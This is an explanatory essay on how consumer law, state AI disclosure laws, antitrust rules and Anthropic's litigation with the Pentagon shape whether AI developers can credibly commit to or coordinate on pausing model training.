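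Consumer law covers some people who don't own shares. In 1998 the activist Marc Kasky sued Nike over its public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that such statements could count as advertising, and Nike settled the next year by paying $1.5 million to a group that monitors factories. California's voters have since restricted such suits to people who lost money or property because of the deception. A subscriber would therefore have to show that she paid for a chatbot partly because she believed the company's safety claims, though consumer protection officials can sue without showing this.

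All of these laws give a company's lawyers a reason to replace "will" with "intends to", or to advise the company to say nothing about pausing so that it can't make a false statement about it.

### The three state AI laws

State legislators have responded by requiring disclosure from the largest developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. These developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and may not retaliate against certain employees who report serious dangers.

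New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is broadly similar, but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. The audits begin in 2028.

None of the three laws requires a developer to pause. New York's legislature originally passed a bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments negotiated with the governor removed that ban and brought the text close to California's.

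California's SB 53 requires a developer to comply with the framework it publishes. If the framework says the developer will stop training in certain circumstances, continuing to train in those circumstances would break the law while that commitment remains in the framework. The developer can remove the commitment if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, or it can leave the commitment out from the start. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate document to satisfy SB 53 and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy. It is unclear whether California can enforce a commitment that appears only in the voluntary policy.

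The fines are small for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The developer in the earlier example stood to gain $600 million by training through a pause and had a 0.6 chance of being discovered. A $1 million fine would have an expected cost of $600,000, a thousandth of the gain.

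These laws probably do more to expose breaches than to punish them. Incident reports, audits and whistleblower protections raise the chance that someone notices a breach, and customers or investors may then impose larger losses than the state can.

### Why rivals may not be allowed to agree

The state laws apply to each developer separately, but Anthropic dropped its commitment mainly because its rivals would not stop too. A joint pause would address this, but American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to hold back better products gives customers less for their money.

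The US government has sued companies before over an agreement to hold back a technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the carmakers settled by promising not to do so. AI developers who made a similar agreement would object that they were holding back something dangerous, whereas the carmakers were holding back a safety device.

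Developers who argue that racing each other makes them careless would be making much the same case that the Supreme Court rejected in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had barred its members from competing on price, on the grounds that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger, and said Congress could change the law if it disagreed.

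Courts are more tolerant of cooperation that improves a product or sets a technical standard. They usually judge it by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to it. An agreement to share test results would probably pass, and a common standard for protecting model weights might too. An agreement that nobody will train a larger model for six months is much harder to defend, although it is the only one of the three that would solve the collective action problem.

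*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay on 12 September 2026 urging the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably in public the same day. On 18 September, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued on behalf of subscribers across the country, arguing that the four companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that this makes a subscription worth less.

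The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, because companies that merely watch each other and act alike don't break the law. A few approving posts about an essay seem like weak evidence of an agreement. Private talks could be better evidence, and Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that the three companies were already working together on safety measures.

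Antitrust damages can be large because a successful plaintiff recovers three times the loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that a six-month slowdown costs each of 50 million subscribers $2 a month in lost value. The total loss is $600 million, so the companies would owe $1.8 billion for keeping to the restraint, even though a restraint normally depends on a penalty for breaking it.

Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and suggested in his essay that the government could "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" without taking part itself. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think companies needed to wait for an exemption, though Abdullahi (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* that OpenAI was asking Congress to clarify whether a coordinated slowdown would be legal.

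Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration later called the request for an antitrust exemption "moat-digging", meaning an attempt by the leading companies to keep others out, according to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse, but also proposed ways to structure safety talks. The suspicion is reasonable, because a joint pause would give the leading companies a rest from expensive competition, and they could use the same meetings to discuss prices.

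In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel of antitrust experts. Almost none wanted Congress to write an exemption. The most common answer was that existing law was adequate but that guidance from the agencies would help, for example through a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. One expert thought a standard-setting organisation could handle safety within the present rules. Another cited the engineers' case and warned that if agencies accepted safety as an excuse for reducing competition, other industries would offer excuses of their own. A third preferred regulation in advance to any private arrangement, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentives to be careful.

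Guidance might be enough for modest cooperation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) notes that the agencies are already revising their rules on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that companies have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests (in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). But a business review letter binds neither courts nor private plaintiffs, so it wouldn't have prevented the September lawsuit. The president's informal approval wouldn't protect companies either, because the Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by showing that officials had tacitly approved it.

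Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, worries that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. Companies can avoid most of the antitrust risk by acting alone, as Anthropic did with its six-week delay. A developer can also publish its own conditions for pausing and let rivals decide for themselves. Without an agreement, however, it has no assurance that they will stop too.

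Competitors may, however, jointly ask the government for a law. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that even the plaintiffs don't object to that. Antitrust law therefore makes the common view more accurate, because it discourages the main private alternative to legislation but lets companies lobby for legislation.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

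Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested what happens when a government objects to one company's restraint. The Pentagon had used Claude under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with surveillance.

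According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told Anthropic on 24 February 2026 that it had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would label the company a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national security, to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated the company as essential to it.

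Anthropic refused. On the 27th President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. The formal label followed on 3 March. A day later a senior Pentagon official was still emailing Amodei about a contract, writing "we are very close here".

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them in public, and had given it no chance to respond first. She also found that the company did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. Anthropic could neither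 change a model nor shut it down after delivering it.

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the court refused to suspend the other label, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the needs of a military at war. On 25 September it upheld the label by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make Claude unreliable in operations. The dissenting judge said that "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" by a contractor is not that kind of risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

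On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. For now, Judge Lin's decision blocks the ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic, but the Pentagon can exclude Claude from purchases covered by the second statute.

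In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a military can't plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of something the military depends on. This is the Pentagon's best argument, and it doesn't depend on officials' angry posts. It is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to help with and Judge Lin said the Pentagon was free to do, but a much weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude in its payroll department.

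Before the March injunction, more than 100 business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with a federal agency. Anthropic told the court that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the value of the $200 million agreement.

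### Can private restraint survive a hostile government?

Anthropic has kept its two restrictions. Its own convictions, its staff and its customers helped, as did nearly 900 Google and OpenAI employees who urged their own companies to refuse the same uses (Fortune, 2026). But the injunction, which came within four weeks, limited the damage from the wider ban. A company in a country with weaker courts might have had to give in.

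The restraint did much less to limit what the military could do, because rivals accepted the "all lawful use" terms, as Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) notes. A government needs only one capable supplier, and it can make refusal expensive for other companies, as Mato Grosso did for the soy traders.

A government that opposed a pause in training would have a somewhat weaker case than the Pentagon had. Models the military already uses would keep working, so nobody could easily claim that the pause had disrupted an operation. Officials might still call the pause a threat to national security if they believed China was catching up, and the D.C. Circuit's majority was willing to defer to that sort of judgement.

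A pausing company would also have less legal protection than Anthropic's victory in California suggests. Judge Lin's free speech ruling depended on evidence that officials were retaliating for public criticism. If they had simply moved their contracts to a developer that was still training, without threatening anyone else's customers, Anthropic would have had little to sue over. Losing those contracts could still make a pause fail, especially if the government also offered the rival computing power or money.
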